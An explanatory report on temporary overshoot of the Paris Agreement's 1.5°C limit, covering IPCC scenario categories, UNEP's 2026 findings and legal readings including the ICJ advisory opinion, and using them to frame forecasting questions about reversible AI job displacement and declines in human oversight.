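# Temporary overshoot of the 1.5°C limit as a model for recording AI outcomes that reverse

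## What is a temperature overshoot, and why might it matter for questions about AI?

A temperature overshoot is a period in which global warming exceeds a stated limit and then returns to or below it by a stated date. Climate researchers mostly apply the idea to the 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that governments adopted in December 2015. They use the term to distinguish a temporary breach of the limit from staying under it or exceeding it permanently.

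Some effects of AI might also be temporary. AI systems might push people out of work for some years before employment recovers, or people might stop supervising those systems closely and later start again. Forecasters usually ask about such outcomes with yes-or-no questions, which have no separate answer for a limit that was crossed only temporarily.

### The Paris temperature goal

Article 2 of the *Paris Agreement*, as published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 2016, sets a goal with two parts, both measured against pre-industrial levels. The first is "holding the increase in the global average temperature to well below 2 °C", and the second is "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C". The wording is firmer for 2°C than for 1.5°C, and lawyers and scientists still disagree about what "pursuing efforts" requires once warming has passed 1.5°C.

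The 1.5°C goal refers to warming averaged over decades, usually measured against 1850–1900 as a stand-in for "pre-industrial" temperatures. A single year above 1.5°C therefore does not by itself show that the goal has been missed. *Limiting the Magnitude and Duration of Overshoot Beyond 1.5°C*, a summary from the Japanese agricultural research institute JIRCAS, makes this point using 2024, the first calendar year above 1.5°C.

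### The terms, on one temperature path

Take an invented path. Warming passes 1.5°C in 2030, climbs to 1.8°C by 2055, then falls slowly and is back at 1.5°C in 2090.

The crossing in 2030 is an *exceedance*, whatever happens afterwards. The whole episode from 2030 to 2090 is an *overshoot* because warming comes back to the limit, provided that someone has set a *return deadline*, the date by which this must happen. For 1.5°C, researchers normally use 2100. The overshoot's *magnitude* is 0.3°C, the distance from the limit to the peak, and its *duration* is sixty years. If warming had instead levelled off at 1.8°C and stayed there, it would be a *permanent exceedance*.

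In *Overshoot*, a review of the concept, Reisinger, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2025) divide mitigation scenarios into those that stay below a given level, those that exceed it and settle above it, and those that exceed it and return within a set time. They also point out that the label depends on the limit used. A path that peaks at 1.8°C and settles just under 1.7°C is an overshoot of 1.7°C but a permanent exceedance of 1.5°C.

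The label also depends on the deadline. If the invented path returned in 2105 instead of 2090, a 2100 deadline would make it a permanent exceedance rather than an overshoot, even though warming was clearly declining. "Permanent" overstates the result, because the test shows only that the indicator had not returned by the deadline. The deadline is a convention, as the climate scientist Carl-Friedrich Schleussner indicated in Carbon Brief's *Overshoot* (2025), a report on the first international conference on the subject. He said climate policy has "no clear language that gives you a specific date". He interprets the duty to pursue efforts as a duty to return as fast as possible, which he takes to mean within this century.

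Magnitude and duration need separate figures because some harms depend more on one than the other. At the same conference, Debra Roberts, a former IPCC working group co-chair, asked whether ten years at 0.2°C above the limit do the same damage as twenty years at 0.1°C above it. The discussion suggested that it depends on the type of damage. For extreme heat the peak may matter most, while sea-level rise builds up over time. This is a good reason to follow the advice of Rogelj, Pirani and colleagues (2026), in *Practical guidance towards consistent use of overshoot terminology*, to give figures for the limit, the peak and the time of return for every such path. If an author leaves out the last two, they say, readers can assume the IPCC's usual values, a peak below 2°C and a return before 2100.

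### Two meanings of one word

In everyday English, an aircraft that overshoots the runway has gone past the end of it, and the word doesn't imply that it comes back. Rogelj and colleagues trace this sense to the 1400s, when overshooting meant travelling further than intended. By the 1970s, people were using the word for electrical and other systems that exceed a target.

The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, at first used the word in the same way. It later added compound terms, such as "overshoot pathway", whose definitions include the return. In the glossary of its latest full assessment, an overshoot pathway is one that rises above a chosen level of warming, greenhouse gas concentration or forcing, and comes back down to that level or lower by a set time. ("Forcing" is the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other influences.) According to the same entry,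 the time above the limit usually lasts from one decade to several.

Readers who know only the ordinary meaning of "overshoot" can take the opposite message from a sentence to readers who know the glossary definition. Rogelj and colleagues give the example of a statement that overshoot of 1.5°C is very challenging to achieve. A specialist understands that returning to 1.5°C is the hard part, but other readers will think the statement says that exceeding 1.5°C is hard, and be confused.

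Experts differ over how to resolve the ambiguity. Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, asked the 2025 conference to stick to the panel's definition, and Reisinger and colleagues also kept it after weighing alternatives. The 2026 guidance instead recommends using "overshoot" alone in its dictionary sense, and writing "overshoot, peak and decline" when the return is part of the story. Andy Reisinger and Anna Pirani co-wrote both papers, so these positions don't represent two fixed camps. The ambiguity also appears in public statements. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was talking about the crossing when he said in October 2026 that the world "can no longer avoid overshooting the 1.5℃ limit", as quoted in Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

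The IPCC's sense of "overshoot" is more useful for sorting outcomes, though the advice to respect the dictionary is probably right for a newspaper. "Exceedance" already names a crossing alone, and English has no other single word for a crossing followed by a timely return. From here on, this report uses "overshoot" to include the return.

### Where warming stands in late 2026

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of the IPCC's main measurements, estimates that human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025 and rising by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.13°C would take a little under five years from 2025. The journal's notice of the paper (Earth System Science Data, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, 2026) gave a similar projection of about four more years from June 2026. Both projections have warming reaching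 1.5°C around 2030.

On 2 September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publicly accepted that warming would pass 1.5°C, which it expects to happen within the next few years. The subtitle of UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot*, "Navigating exceedance of 1.5°C and pathways towards return", distinguishes passing the limit from returning to it. According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, this was the first time the agency had called staying below the limit impossible rather than unlikely. In the foreword, Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, wrote that the goal "must now be approached from above", meaning that the goal is still 1.5°C but the world now has to reach it by cooling.

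UNEP calls the path of overshoot, peak and decline "simply the best remaining option", and thinks a return to 1.5°C this century becomes increasingly hard if warming peaks above 1.8°C. Richard Betts, who co-wrote the report, told the Associated Press that the world would probably spend "many, many decades" above the limit (Borenstein, 2026, *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says*). Rob Jackson, a Stanford climate scientist who did not work on the report, told the same reporter that a return was the best hope but "absolutely not" likely.

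UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report* of October 2026 finds that in the most favourable path it assessed, warming peaks at roughly 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about a 50% chance of being back at 1.5°C or below by 2100, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). That path requires countries to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Their current pledges, if carried out in full, would cut them by 11% to 15%. Under present policies, warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 and continue rising. The world is therefore heading for permanent exceedance. It might still keep the overshoot temporary, but that would take an effort that no large group of countries has yet begun.

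### Forecasting questions

A forecasting question asks about a future event precisely enough that people can agree on the answer once a set date has passed. Forecasters give each possible answer a probability beforehand, as volunteers do on the well-known website Metaculus. Afterwards, someone resolves the question by declaring which answer was correct, and the forecasters receive scores based on the probability they gave that answer.

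The *resolution criteria* are the written rules for that last step. They specify the data source, the limit, the dates and anything else people might later dispute. The answer to "Did global warming exceed 1.5°C by the end of 2025?" depends on these criteria. It is yes if they refer to the average of any calendar year, because 2024 exceeded the limit, and no if they refer to a 20-year average. Forecasters who did well under one set of rules would therefore have done badly under the other.

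Two kinds of AI outcome matter here. *AI displacement* is the loss of jobs, hours or earnings because AI systems do work that people did. It is harder to measure than temperature because it requires showing that AI caused the loss, and employment in a trade can also fall in a recession or when customers lose interest. *Oversight erosion* is a gradual decline in people's ability to check, correct or stop AI systems, or in how often they do so. One can decline without the other. For example, a software team may still have engineers who could find the faults in AI-written code, but have stopped asking them to look.

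Suppose a forecaster wants to ask about displacement among customer-service workers and picks their unemployment rate as the indicator, with 8% as the limit. All the figures are invented. The rate passes 8% in 2029, peaks at 11%, then falls back below 8% in 2032 and stays there. The question closes at the end of 2035. The forecaster could naturally phrase it as a yes-or-no question in two ways.

| What the rate does | "Will it go above 8% before 2036?" | "Will it be above 8% at the end of 2035?" |
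|---|---|---|
| Stays below 8% throughout | No | No |
| Goes above in 2029, back below in 2032 | Yes | No |
| Goes above in 2029 and stays there | Yes | Yes |

The three bad years get the same answer as a lasting collapse of the trade under the first wording, and the same answer as if nothing had happened under the second. With the second wording, a reader who checks the record in 2036 won't see that people were out of work in 2030. A forecaster who expected exactly this rise and fall can't say so in answering either question. On the first, she scores no better than a colleague who was equally sure the threshold would be crossed but thought the jobs would never come back.

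The same thing happens with oversight. If the indicator is the share of AI-written code that nobody reviews before a company uses it, that share might pass a limit of 50% in 2029 and fall back below it in 2032 after an expensive accident, and the table would look the same.

For climate, the two wordings can lead to very different probabilities. "Will warming exceed 1.5°C before 2100?" should now get a probability close to 100%. "Will warming be above 1.5°C in 2100?" should get about 50% if the world follows UNEP's most favourable path, and far more if it does not. The first figure alone doesn't indicate whether warming can still return below 1.5°C, which is now the focus of debate in climate policy.

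The comparison has limits because governments negotiated the 1.5°C figure and scientists have largely settled how to measure warming against it, while no treaty sets a maximum for AI displacement or a minimum for oversight. Whoever writes the question therefore has to choose the limit and the return deadline, and with them what will count as a recovery. Even with a well-chosen indicator, a return to within the limit shows only *indicator recovery*, meaning that the measured quantity is back in its earlier range, whether or not anyone has repaired the harm done in the meantime. For example, when unemployment among customer-service workers drops below 8% again, some of those workers may have found jobs at lower pay. Others may have given up looking, which would itself help lower the rate because only people looking for work count as unemployed.

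## How did climate science come to sort futures into three outcomes?

Well before the Paris Agreement set a temperature limit, climate modellers were drawing paths that exceed a limit and later fall back below it. At first the limit was an amount of greenhouse gas in the air.

### From concentrations to temperature

The UN climate convention of 1992 aims to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". That wording leaves open whether concentrations may temporarily exceed a safe level before stabilising. Reisinger and colleagues found that early studies used overshoot paths mostly to make the conceptual point that the danger depends on the path concentrations take as well as on their final level. Other researchers showed that a temporary excess could make a long-term target cheaper to reach. The IPCC reflected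 this work in its fourth assessment in 2007, but gave it little prominence and did not discuss in detail what emissions such paths would involve.

The saving has a lot to do with how modellers set up the problem. They usually pick a target first and then run an economic model to find emissions that would meet it. In much of the research behind the fifth assessment, as the IPCC later noted, the target applied at the end of the century. Because of that date, a path could exceed the target in 2060 and still meet it by 2100, without anyone having to argue for overshoot. Models of this kind usually give future costs less weight than present ones, so putting off some of the cuts and removing carbon dioxide from the air later tends to look cheaper.

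In its fifth assessment, of 2013 and 2014, the IPCC still sorted scenarios by concentration, and it nearly always used "overshoot" for concentrations too. Yet the lowest of its four standard scenarios, RCP2.6, already included a temperature overshoot, since its temperature peaked and fell before the end of the century. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and the number refers to the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Reisinger and colleagues say the IPCC treated the temperature overshoot more as an incidental result than as a main feature of the scenario.

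In 2015 governments named 1.5°C as a limit, when the world was already close to it. For its 2018 special report on 1.5°C, the IPCC sorted the most ambitious scenarios by how likely they were to exceed that level, and it included "overshoot" in a category's name. The panel kept these categories in its sixth assessment, the first in which it also examined overshoot as a question of physical science.

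By 2026, some of the people who had built the early scenarios were treating overshoot as something to plan for. Keywan Riahi and Detlef van Vuuren, whose older studies the IPCC lists among those with end-of-century targets, co-wrote *Implications of overshoot for climate mitigation strategies*, published that year in Nature Climate Change. The lead author, Massimo Tavoni, called overshoot "no longer just an abstract scenario" in *Overshoot reshapes climate strategies*, a press release from the Euro-Mediterranean Center on Climate Change (CMCC). He wants modellers to account for ecological and social effects as well as physical ones, and to treat uncertainty more carefully.

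### The categories of the Sixth Assessment Report

A modelled pathway is a schedule of emissions, and nobody knows exactly how much warming a given schedule would cause. The IPCC therefore ran the pathways through emulators, which are fast, simplified climate models, to cover the range of plausible climate responses. This gives each pathway two probabilities that can differ greatly: that warming exceeds 1.5°C at some point in the century, and that it is within 1.5°C in 2100.

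Suppose a pathway has a hundred equally likely climate responses. In 38, warming never reaches 1.5°C. In 32, it exceeds 1.5°C but falls back below that level by 2100, and in the other 30 it is still above 1.5°C in 2100. The pathway then has a 62% probability of exceeding 1.5°C and a 70% probability of being below it in 2100.

The IPCC set out its rules for sorting futures in the summary for policymakers of its 2022 report on mitigation. The rules define eight categories, C1 to C8, of which the three lowest matter here.

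| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC's label | "limit warming to 1.5°C (>50%) with no or limited overshoot" | "return warming to 1.5°C (>50%) after a high overshoot" | "limit warming to 2°C (>67%)" |
| Probability of exceeding 1.5°C during the century | 67% or less | More than 67% | No test |
| Probability of being within 1.5°C in 2100 | More than 50% | More than 50% | No test |
| Probability of staying within 2°C all century | No test | No test | More than 67% |
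| Size of the overshoot, as the IPCC describes it | Up to about 0.1°C | 0.1°C to 0.3°C | Not stated |
| Number of scenarios | 97 | 133 | 311 |

The invented pathway belongs in C1. If warming briefly passed 1.5°C in eight more of the hundred cases, the probability of exceeding the limit would rise to 70% and the pathway would move to C2, although its chance of being within 1.5°C in 2100 would stay the same.

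The IPCC formally defines C1 and C2 by the probabilities. The figures in degrees are rough equivalents, and the IPCC adds that in both categories the excess may last "for up to several decades".

C3 has no criterion for 1.5°C, but the categories do not overlap, and C1 and C2 include every scenario with a better than even chance of being within 1.5°C in 2100. A C3 scenario therefore has at best an even chance. In the median C3 scenario, warming is still 1.6°C in 2100, which makes it a permanent exceedance of 1.5°C if 2100 is the deadline. The IPCC doesn't use that term for C3, and someone who reads only the label learns that the scenario limits warming to 2°C, but not whether it exceeds 1.5°C.

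Warming peaks at 1.7°C in the median scenarios of both C2 and C3. In the C2 scenario, people remove a net 360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air between reaching net zero and 2100, and warming falls to 1.4°C. In the C3 scenario, they remove 40 billion tonnes, and warming falls only to 1.6°C. An observer could have trouble telling the two scenarios apart during the first half of the century.

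These categories do not quite match the three outcomes that Reisinger and colleagues distinguish, because C1 combines staying below the limit with mild cases of exceeding it and returning. The IPCC also sorts emissions pathways by their odds rather than sorting individual outcomes, and all three outcomes occur within the single C1 pathway in the example above. A forecasting question resolves on the one outcome that happens, so the IPCC's limit and deadline can be reused for it, but not the probability thresholds.

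The scenario counts show what researchers chose to model, not how likely each outcome is. The 541 scenarios in C1 to C3 belong to a set of 1,202. C1 contains 97 of these, or 8%, but this doesn't mean the world has an 8% chance of following a C1 path. The IPCC warns that its pathways "are neither predictions nor forecasts". A larger share of researchers had designed scenarios to keep overshoot small than at the time of the 2018 report, which reflects their research priorities rather than the climate's prospects.

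### How "limit warming to 1.5°C" came to include exceeding it

To "limit warming to 1.5°C" would ordinarily mean never exceeding that level, but the phrase acquired a looser meaning in the IPCC's 2018 report. According to Reisinger and colleagues, very few of the scenarios available to the IPCC stayed below 1.5°C throughout. Even among the most ambitious, with global emissions falling from 2020, most exceeded it for several decades on the best estimate. The IPCC chose a wider category over a strict one that would have been almost empty, and called its members "pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot".

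Reisinger and colleagues write that this choice "normalized the notion" that the world could exceed a warming limit for a time and still meet it, as long as warming fell back to that level before 2100. They add that the same report largely left the risks of doing so as a knowledge gap. The IPCC thus included overshoot in its most ambitious category before researchers could say how much worse it would be than staying below the limit.

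The IPCC's label is partly defensible. The full wording mentions overshoot, and a category with almost no members would not have given governments much of a benchmark. In its sixth assessment, the panel also used the verb "return" for C2, which is more candid. But people shorten labels. Without "with no or limited overshoot", the C1 label reads as a plain statement that warming stays within 1.5°C, which is more likely false than true for the typical C1 scenario. The median probability that a C1 scenario's peak stays below 1.5°C is 38%. The "(>50%)" in the label refers only to 2100.

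The definitions also differ in when the limit applies. C3 scenarios have to keep *peak* warming within 2°C "throughout the 21st century", whereas C1 and C2 scenarios have to keep warming within 1.5°C "in 2100". The same list therefore uses "limit" for both a maximum that applies all century and a level that warming must not exceed at the end of it.

Reisinger and colleagues think governments have found the vagueness useful because it lets them call their actions consistent with 1.5°C while warming exceeds it. They note that the declarations from UN climate summits never mention overshoot, although the promise to "keep 1.5°C within reach" now depends on it. The Paris Agreement neither mentions overshoot nor rules it out, and what the Agreement requires is a legal question.

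### How the limit and the deadline decide the class

The path that peaks at 1.8°C and settles just under 1.7°C is an overshoot of a 1.7°C limit but a permanent exceedance of a 1.5°C limit. The overshoot has a magnitude of 0.1°C and ends when warming falls below 1.7°C. The exceedance peaks at 0.3°C, and nearly 0.2°C of it remains permanently. A later deadline would not change either classification, because warming has stopped falling.

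A path that is at 1.55°C in 2100 and 1.45°C in 2120 crosses 1.5°C in 2110 if it cools steadily. It is a permanent exceedance if the deadline for return is 2100, but an overshoot if the deadline is 2125. If the path has cooled at the same rate, 0.05°C per decade, since peaking in 2050, its peak was 1.8°C. This table gives its class for four possible limits.

| Limit | Year warming is back at the limit | Class with a 2100 deadline | Class with a 2125 deadline |
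|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7°C | 2070 | Overshoot | Overshoot |
| 1.6°C | 2090 | Overshoot | Overshoot |
| 1.5°C | 2110 | Permanent exceedance | Overshoot |
| 1.4°C | 2130 | Permanent exceedance | Permanent exceedance |

With the usual limit of 1.5°C and deadline of 2100, this steadily cooling path gets the same class as the one that levelled off just under 1.7°C. The IPCC would probably put both in C3. But people born in 2090 would live to see temperatures return to 1.5°C only on the cooling path.

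One of the IPCC's illustrative pathways, called "Neg", relies on very large removals of carbon dioxide. Warming peaks around 2060 and drops below 1.5°C shortly after 2100. The rules would put Neg in C3, but the panel placed it in C2 and explained in a note to the table that it "strongly exhibits the characteristics" of a high-overshoot pathway. Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about how to limit warming* presents Neg as a pathway with warming below 1.5°C *in* 2100. Membership of C2 normally implies this, but the IPCC's note contradicts it for Neg.

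Moving Neg was reasonable because an illustrative pathway is meant to show what a type looks like, and a few years' delay does not change the type. Someone who writes a forecasting question couldn't do the same. If people had given probabilities on the understanding that the deadline was 2100, a decision in 2101 to accept a near miss would lower the scores of those who had read the rules correctly. The resolution criteria have to include any tolerance for late returns from the start.

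A scenario can also change category when the method for estimating its warming changes, even if its emissions stay the same. Between the 2018 report and the sixth assessment, the IPCC updated how it converts emissions into warming. For the same scenarios, the new methods gave peaks up to about 0.05°C lower on average, and warming in 2100 about 0.1°C lower. These differences are small, but C1 allows an overshoot of only about 0.1°C, and the IPCC acknowledges that the update changed the category of some scenarios.

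### The first category closes

Scenarios in the lowest category were getting warmer well before the category closed. The IPCC reported in 2022 that C1 pathways had, on average, higher median peak warming than pathways in the same category in 2018, even though the new methods lowered the estimates. Emissions had risen since 2017, so newer scenarios started from a higher level. This moved them closer to the category's upper limit, though its label had not changed.

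All 97 C1 scenarios also assume that governments adopt the necessary policies between 2020 and 2025. In the median scenario, annual greenhouse gas emissions fall to the equivalent of 31 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030. The IPCC pointed out that if countries did no more by 2030 than they had pledged before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, no later effort could produce a C1 pathway, because the probability of exceeding 1.5°C would already be too high.

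Emissions in 2025 were about 58.4 billion tonnes, according to the Mail & Guardian's account of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2026*. They would have to fall by nearly half in five years to reach the C1 median. In September 2026, UNEP gave up on staying below 1.5°C. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that the world could emit only 130 billion tonnes from 2026 onward and stay under the limit. That would last a little over three years at the current rate of about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

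UNEP writes in its October report that the opportunity to close the emissions gap with "no or limited" overshoot "has been lost". The Mail & Guardian explains this as meaning there is no longer any chance of keeping the excess within 0.1°C. UNEP's lowest remaining path would cut emissions by 18% from 2025 levels by 2030, to around 48 billion tonnes. That is far above the 21 to 36 billion tonnes that covers nearly all C1 scenarios, and well inside the range for C2.

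A category can therefore become empty without anyone changing its definition. C1 is as coherent as it was in 2018 and can still describe what was once possible, but governments can no longer choose a path that fits it. The IPCC had measured the shortfall in countries' pledges against C1, so such comparisons need a new reference path. UNEP now uses one that peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C, which it regards as "still aligned with the long-term temperature goal of the Paris Agreement", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The temperature for 2100 is the same as before, but the overshoot allowed before then has risen from about 0.1°C to as much as 0.3°C. UNEP is open about this change, but someone comparing headlines about "1.5°C-aligned" cuts from 2022 and 2026 could easily miss it.

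Deleting the empty category, or widening it until something fits, would be a mistake. If "no or limited" were widened to include an overshoot of 0.3°C, the record would no longer show that the world had lost an option, or roughly when. Similarly, if a forecasting question stays open for decades, an answer that has become impossible should remain on the list with a probability of zero, because the earlier forecasts make sense only alongside the full set of answers available at the time.

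C2 may be the next category to become unreachable. It requires a better than even chance of being within 1.5°C in 2100, and UNEP's most favourable path has only about an even chance, which puts it on the boundary with C3. The path's peak is also near the top of the IPCC's range for a high overshoot, the kind C2 describes. The Mail & Guardian also reports UNEP's estimate that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to the peak. Five more such years would raise the path's peak to between 1.8°C and 1.9°C, above the IPCC's range for C2.

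## Does exceeding 1.5°C and returning count as missing the Paris goal?

In February 2024 Copernicus, the EU's climate monitoring service, announced that the previous twelve months had averaged more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Newspapers reported that the Earth had "breached" a threshold. In Legal Planet's *We Crossed 1.5 C. Did We Breach the Paris Agreement?*, Ted Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, said the world had not breached the Paris target, since the long-term trend was still below 1.5°C.

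His answer is about measurement, and it will probably stop being true around 2030. Whether the world will then have "breached the Paris Agreement" is harder to say, because the phrase can mean that warming exceeded the limit, that the world missed its goal, or that a state broke the law. Scientists can determine the first from temperature records. The second depends on how one interprets the treaty, and the third depends on what the state's government did, which temperature records don't show.

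### One path, different answers

This table gives the answers on both the limit and the goal for four invented paths, with 2100 as the return deadline. The treaty gives no figure for "well below 2°C", so the table assumes that a peak of 1.8°C qualifies.

| Path | Did warming exceed 1.5°C? | Did the world miss the goal, if the treaty forbids any exceedance? | Did the world miss the goal, if the treaty permits a temporary one? |
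|---|---|---|---|
| Never goes above 1.4°C | No | No | No |
| Peaks at 1.8°C, back at 1.5°C in 2090 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peaks at 1.8°C, settles at 1.7°C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peaks at 2.1°C, back at 1.5°C in 2095 | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the peak was too high |

The two interpretations differ only on the path that peaks at 1.8°C and returns, which is close to the best path UNEP still considers available. The table has no column for whether states broke the law, because a state could have done so or not on any of the four paths.

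### How people read the temperature goal

On the strict view, exceeding 1.5°C means missing the goal, even if temperatures later fall back to that level. Evan George, who interviewed Parson, had written in 2023 that the IPCC should declare the 1.5°C target dead. At the UN climate summit of November 2026, Panama threatened to object to any final text that did not acknowledge that goals to limit warming were failing, according to The New Indian Express' *Turkey's final draft at UN climate talks doesn't mention the fossil fuels*.

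The case for this view rests on why governments chose the limit. According to Article 2, staying within 1.5°C "would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change". People who live through sixty years above 1.5°C do not get that reduction, and many will die before temperatures return. Parson recalls that the 1.5°C figure is in the treaty because small island states insisted on it, knowing that 2°C would leave many of them under water. A promise to be back at 1.5°C in 2090 is worth much less to them than a promise to stay below it.

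The treaty's wording gives the strict view less support. Governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and they can fail at that and keep trying. *Understanding the Paris Agreement's Long Term Temperature Goal* (2022), from the research institute Climate Analytics, bases its interpretation on this wording. It argues that the treaty has a single goal, with 1.5°C as the long-term limit. On its account, this goal could mean either that warming must never exceed 1.5°C, or that it may do so temporarily if it peaks well below 2°C and governments then bring it back below 1.5°C.

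The first condition comes from the verb "holding", which means that warming must stay well below 2°C throughout, so a path can't go above that level and come back. "Pursuing efforts" applies to 1.5°C, and on this reading those efforts continue for as long as warming is above the limit. The institute therefore rejects the common idea that governments can choose between an upper and a lower limit in the treaty.

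Article 4 of the treaty is also consistent with temperatures peaking and then declining. Under it, governments aim for net zero greenhouse gas emissions in the second half of the century. Some methane from farming will remain, and people will have to balance it by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than methane, temperatures slowly fall if these removals continue year after year. A government that kept to Article 4 would therefore help cool the planet, whether or not warming had already passed 1.5°C.

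The permissive reading has a serious gap because it sets no date for returning below 1.5°C. Climate Analytics describes an obligation to reduce temperatures below that level but does not derive a year from the text, and Schleussner's "within this century" is his interpretation of how fast governments can act. Without a date, there is no point at which a government has clearly failed. If warming were still 1.6°C in 2150, it could say that it was pursuing efforts. The strict reading at least makes it clear when the goal has been missed.

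Climate Analytics also translated the goal into probabilities in 2022. It considered a path compatible with the treaty if it had at least a 90% chance of staying below 2°C and a 33% to 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C, which is in effect the IPCC's category C1. Since UNEP now accepts that warming will pass 1.5°C, no path can meet the 1.5°C condition. The duty to return doesn't depend on those numbers, but anyone who relies on the institute's interpretation today needs a new test for which returns are good enough.

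UNEP and Guterres hold that the goal still stands and that governments now have to meet it by bringing warming back down to 1.5°C. Guterres told delegates in November 2026 that any overshoot must be "as small as possible for as short a time as possible", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nations grapple with loss of 1.5 deg C target* (2026). Parson's description of the damage supports them, although he regards 1.5°C as a political target. He compares the harm from warming to a skateboard ramp that gets steeper, so that going from 2°C to 2.5°C does more damage than going from 1.5°C to 2°C. Damage does not jump suddenly at 1.5°C, but each further tenth of a degree does more harm than the one before, so the reason to avoid more warming is stronger once the limit has been passed.

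This is a good argument for keeping 1.5°C as the target. It leaves open whether governments missed the goal by exceeding it, and someone could consistently say that governments missed it and should still return to 1.5°C.

Joeri Rogelj, the lead author of the 2026 guidance on terminology, and Lavanya Rajamani, a professor of international environmental law at Oxford, defend the limit on other grounds. In their 2025 Science article, *The pursuit of 1.5°C endures*, they treat it as a standard that still applies to governments. In *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, Rajamani gives reasons for strengthening its legal weight. Since 2015, the IPCC has found discernible differences between the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. Since 2021, governments have shifted the emphasis of their joint decisions towards 1.5°C. Human rights bodies have used the limit for years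 to judge whether states are doing enough to protect people. These reasons still hold once warming reaches 1.5°C, and the evidence of harm above that level becomes more relevant.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, what international law obliges states to do about climate change and what follows if they don't. The court answered on 23 July 2025 in an advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States' Climate Obligations* explains that the opinion does not bind states or national courts but carries considerable legal weight.

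The Court considered 1.5°C to be "the parties' agreed primary temperature goal" under the Paris Agreement. It acknowledged that the treaty's text presents well below 2°C as the goal and 1.5°C as an additional effort. But the Vienna Convention, which sets the rules for interpreting treaties, requires later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning to be taken into account. The judges found two such agreements: in Glasgow in 2021 governments resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and in Dubai in 2023 they encouraged one another to submit climate plans aligned with that limit.

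The Court's phrasing gives little support to either side of the overshoot dispute. At one point the Court paraphrases the goal as being to "hold" the temperature increase below 1.5°C. The treaty uses that verb only for 2°C, and on Climate Analytics' strict reading of it, any exceedance would be a failure. In the next paragraph the judges quote a finding from Dubai that limiting warming to 1.5°C "with no or limited overshoot" would require cutting emissions to 43% below the 2019 level by 2030 and 60% below it by 2035. This wording implies that a small overshoot can be consistent with the goal. Both passages concern the content of national climate plans, so neither is a ruling on temporary exceedance.

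The opinion is much clearer about what states must do. The temperature goal is an obligation "addressed to all parties as a whole", and each state also has its own duties. Some are obligations of result, which a state breaches if it doesn't produce the result. For example, every party must submit a new climate plan, known as a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Others are obligations of conduct, such as pursuing domestic measures that aim to carry out the plan. A state meets these obligations if it uses all the means it has, even if it misses the objective.

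States also have less freedom over the content of their plans than several of them had argued. Each plan must be more demanding than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Together, the plans must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The Court called the standard of care "stringent", though what a country must do to meet it depends on its past emissions, level of development and circumstances.

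Suppose warming follows the path that peaks at 1.8°C and returns in 2090. Country A adopts the most demanding plan it can manage and enforces it, but a run of dry years empties its reservoirs, so it burns more gas than planned and misses its target. Country B submits a plan so weak that it meets its target without changing anything. By the Court's standards, A has probably still complied with the law, while B has probably broken it by submitting such a weak plan. Both conclusions would be the same if warming had stopped at 1.4°C.

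IISD's summary calls 1.5°C a "legally binding target", which is easy to misread. Each state is bound by duties about plans and measures, not by the temperature itself. If all the plans together lead to 2.6°C, at least some countries have probably promised too little, but a court would have to examine each country's plan to find out which.

The dispute over the goal affects these duties in one way. If the treaty forbids any exceedance, no set of plans can now achieve the goal, so the Court's test for plans is impossible to pass. If the treaty permits a temporary exceedance, the test requires plans capable of bringing warming back to 1.5°C. Lawyers who want to keep the duty enforceable therefore have a good reason to prefer the permissive reading, even if they oppose overshoot.

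### How much force the opinion has

Rajamani, who advised Vanuatu in the case, expects the Court's finding on 1.5°C to be perhaps its most influential contribution to climate law. National judges have begun to use it. In January 2026 a court in The Hague cited the opinion, among other sources, when it found that Dutch climate policy was unlawful because it did not contribute fairly to keeping warming to a maximum of 1.5°C. In August 2025 a federal court in Porto Alegre relied on the same passages in a case about licensing coal plants, but an appeal court overturned its decision and the case still awaits a ruling on the merits.

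Rajamani finds the Court's reasoning less convincing. The Glasgow and Dubai decisions both reaffirm the whole range from well below 2°C to 1.5°C, and she finds no sign that governments agreed to discard the upper end. At the November 2025 climate summit in Belém, four months after the opinion, governments reaffirmed the full text of Article 2. She thinks one could read this as a rejection of the Court's interpretation or, at best, as deliberate indifference to it.

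Rajamani also suggests why governments might want to keep the 2°C wording. With warming about to exceed 1.5°C, the wording gives them a "safety net" against the accusation that they have frustrated the treaty's purpose. If the goal is well below 2°C and 1.5°C is only an aspiration, a path that peaks at 1.8°C might not miss the goal at all, even if warming never returns to 1.5°C. Neither the strict nor the permissive reading in the table allows for that. This interpretation is the easiest for a government to satisfy, and she considers it the closest to the plain text.

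Judge Tladi made a stronger case for 1.5°C in a separate declaration. He argued that, given what scientists now know, treating "well below 2°C" as the main target would undermine the treaty's object and purpose. Rajamani thinks more reasoning of this kind would have strengthened the opinion.

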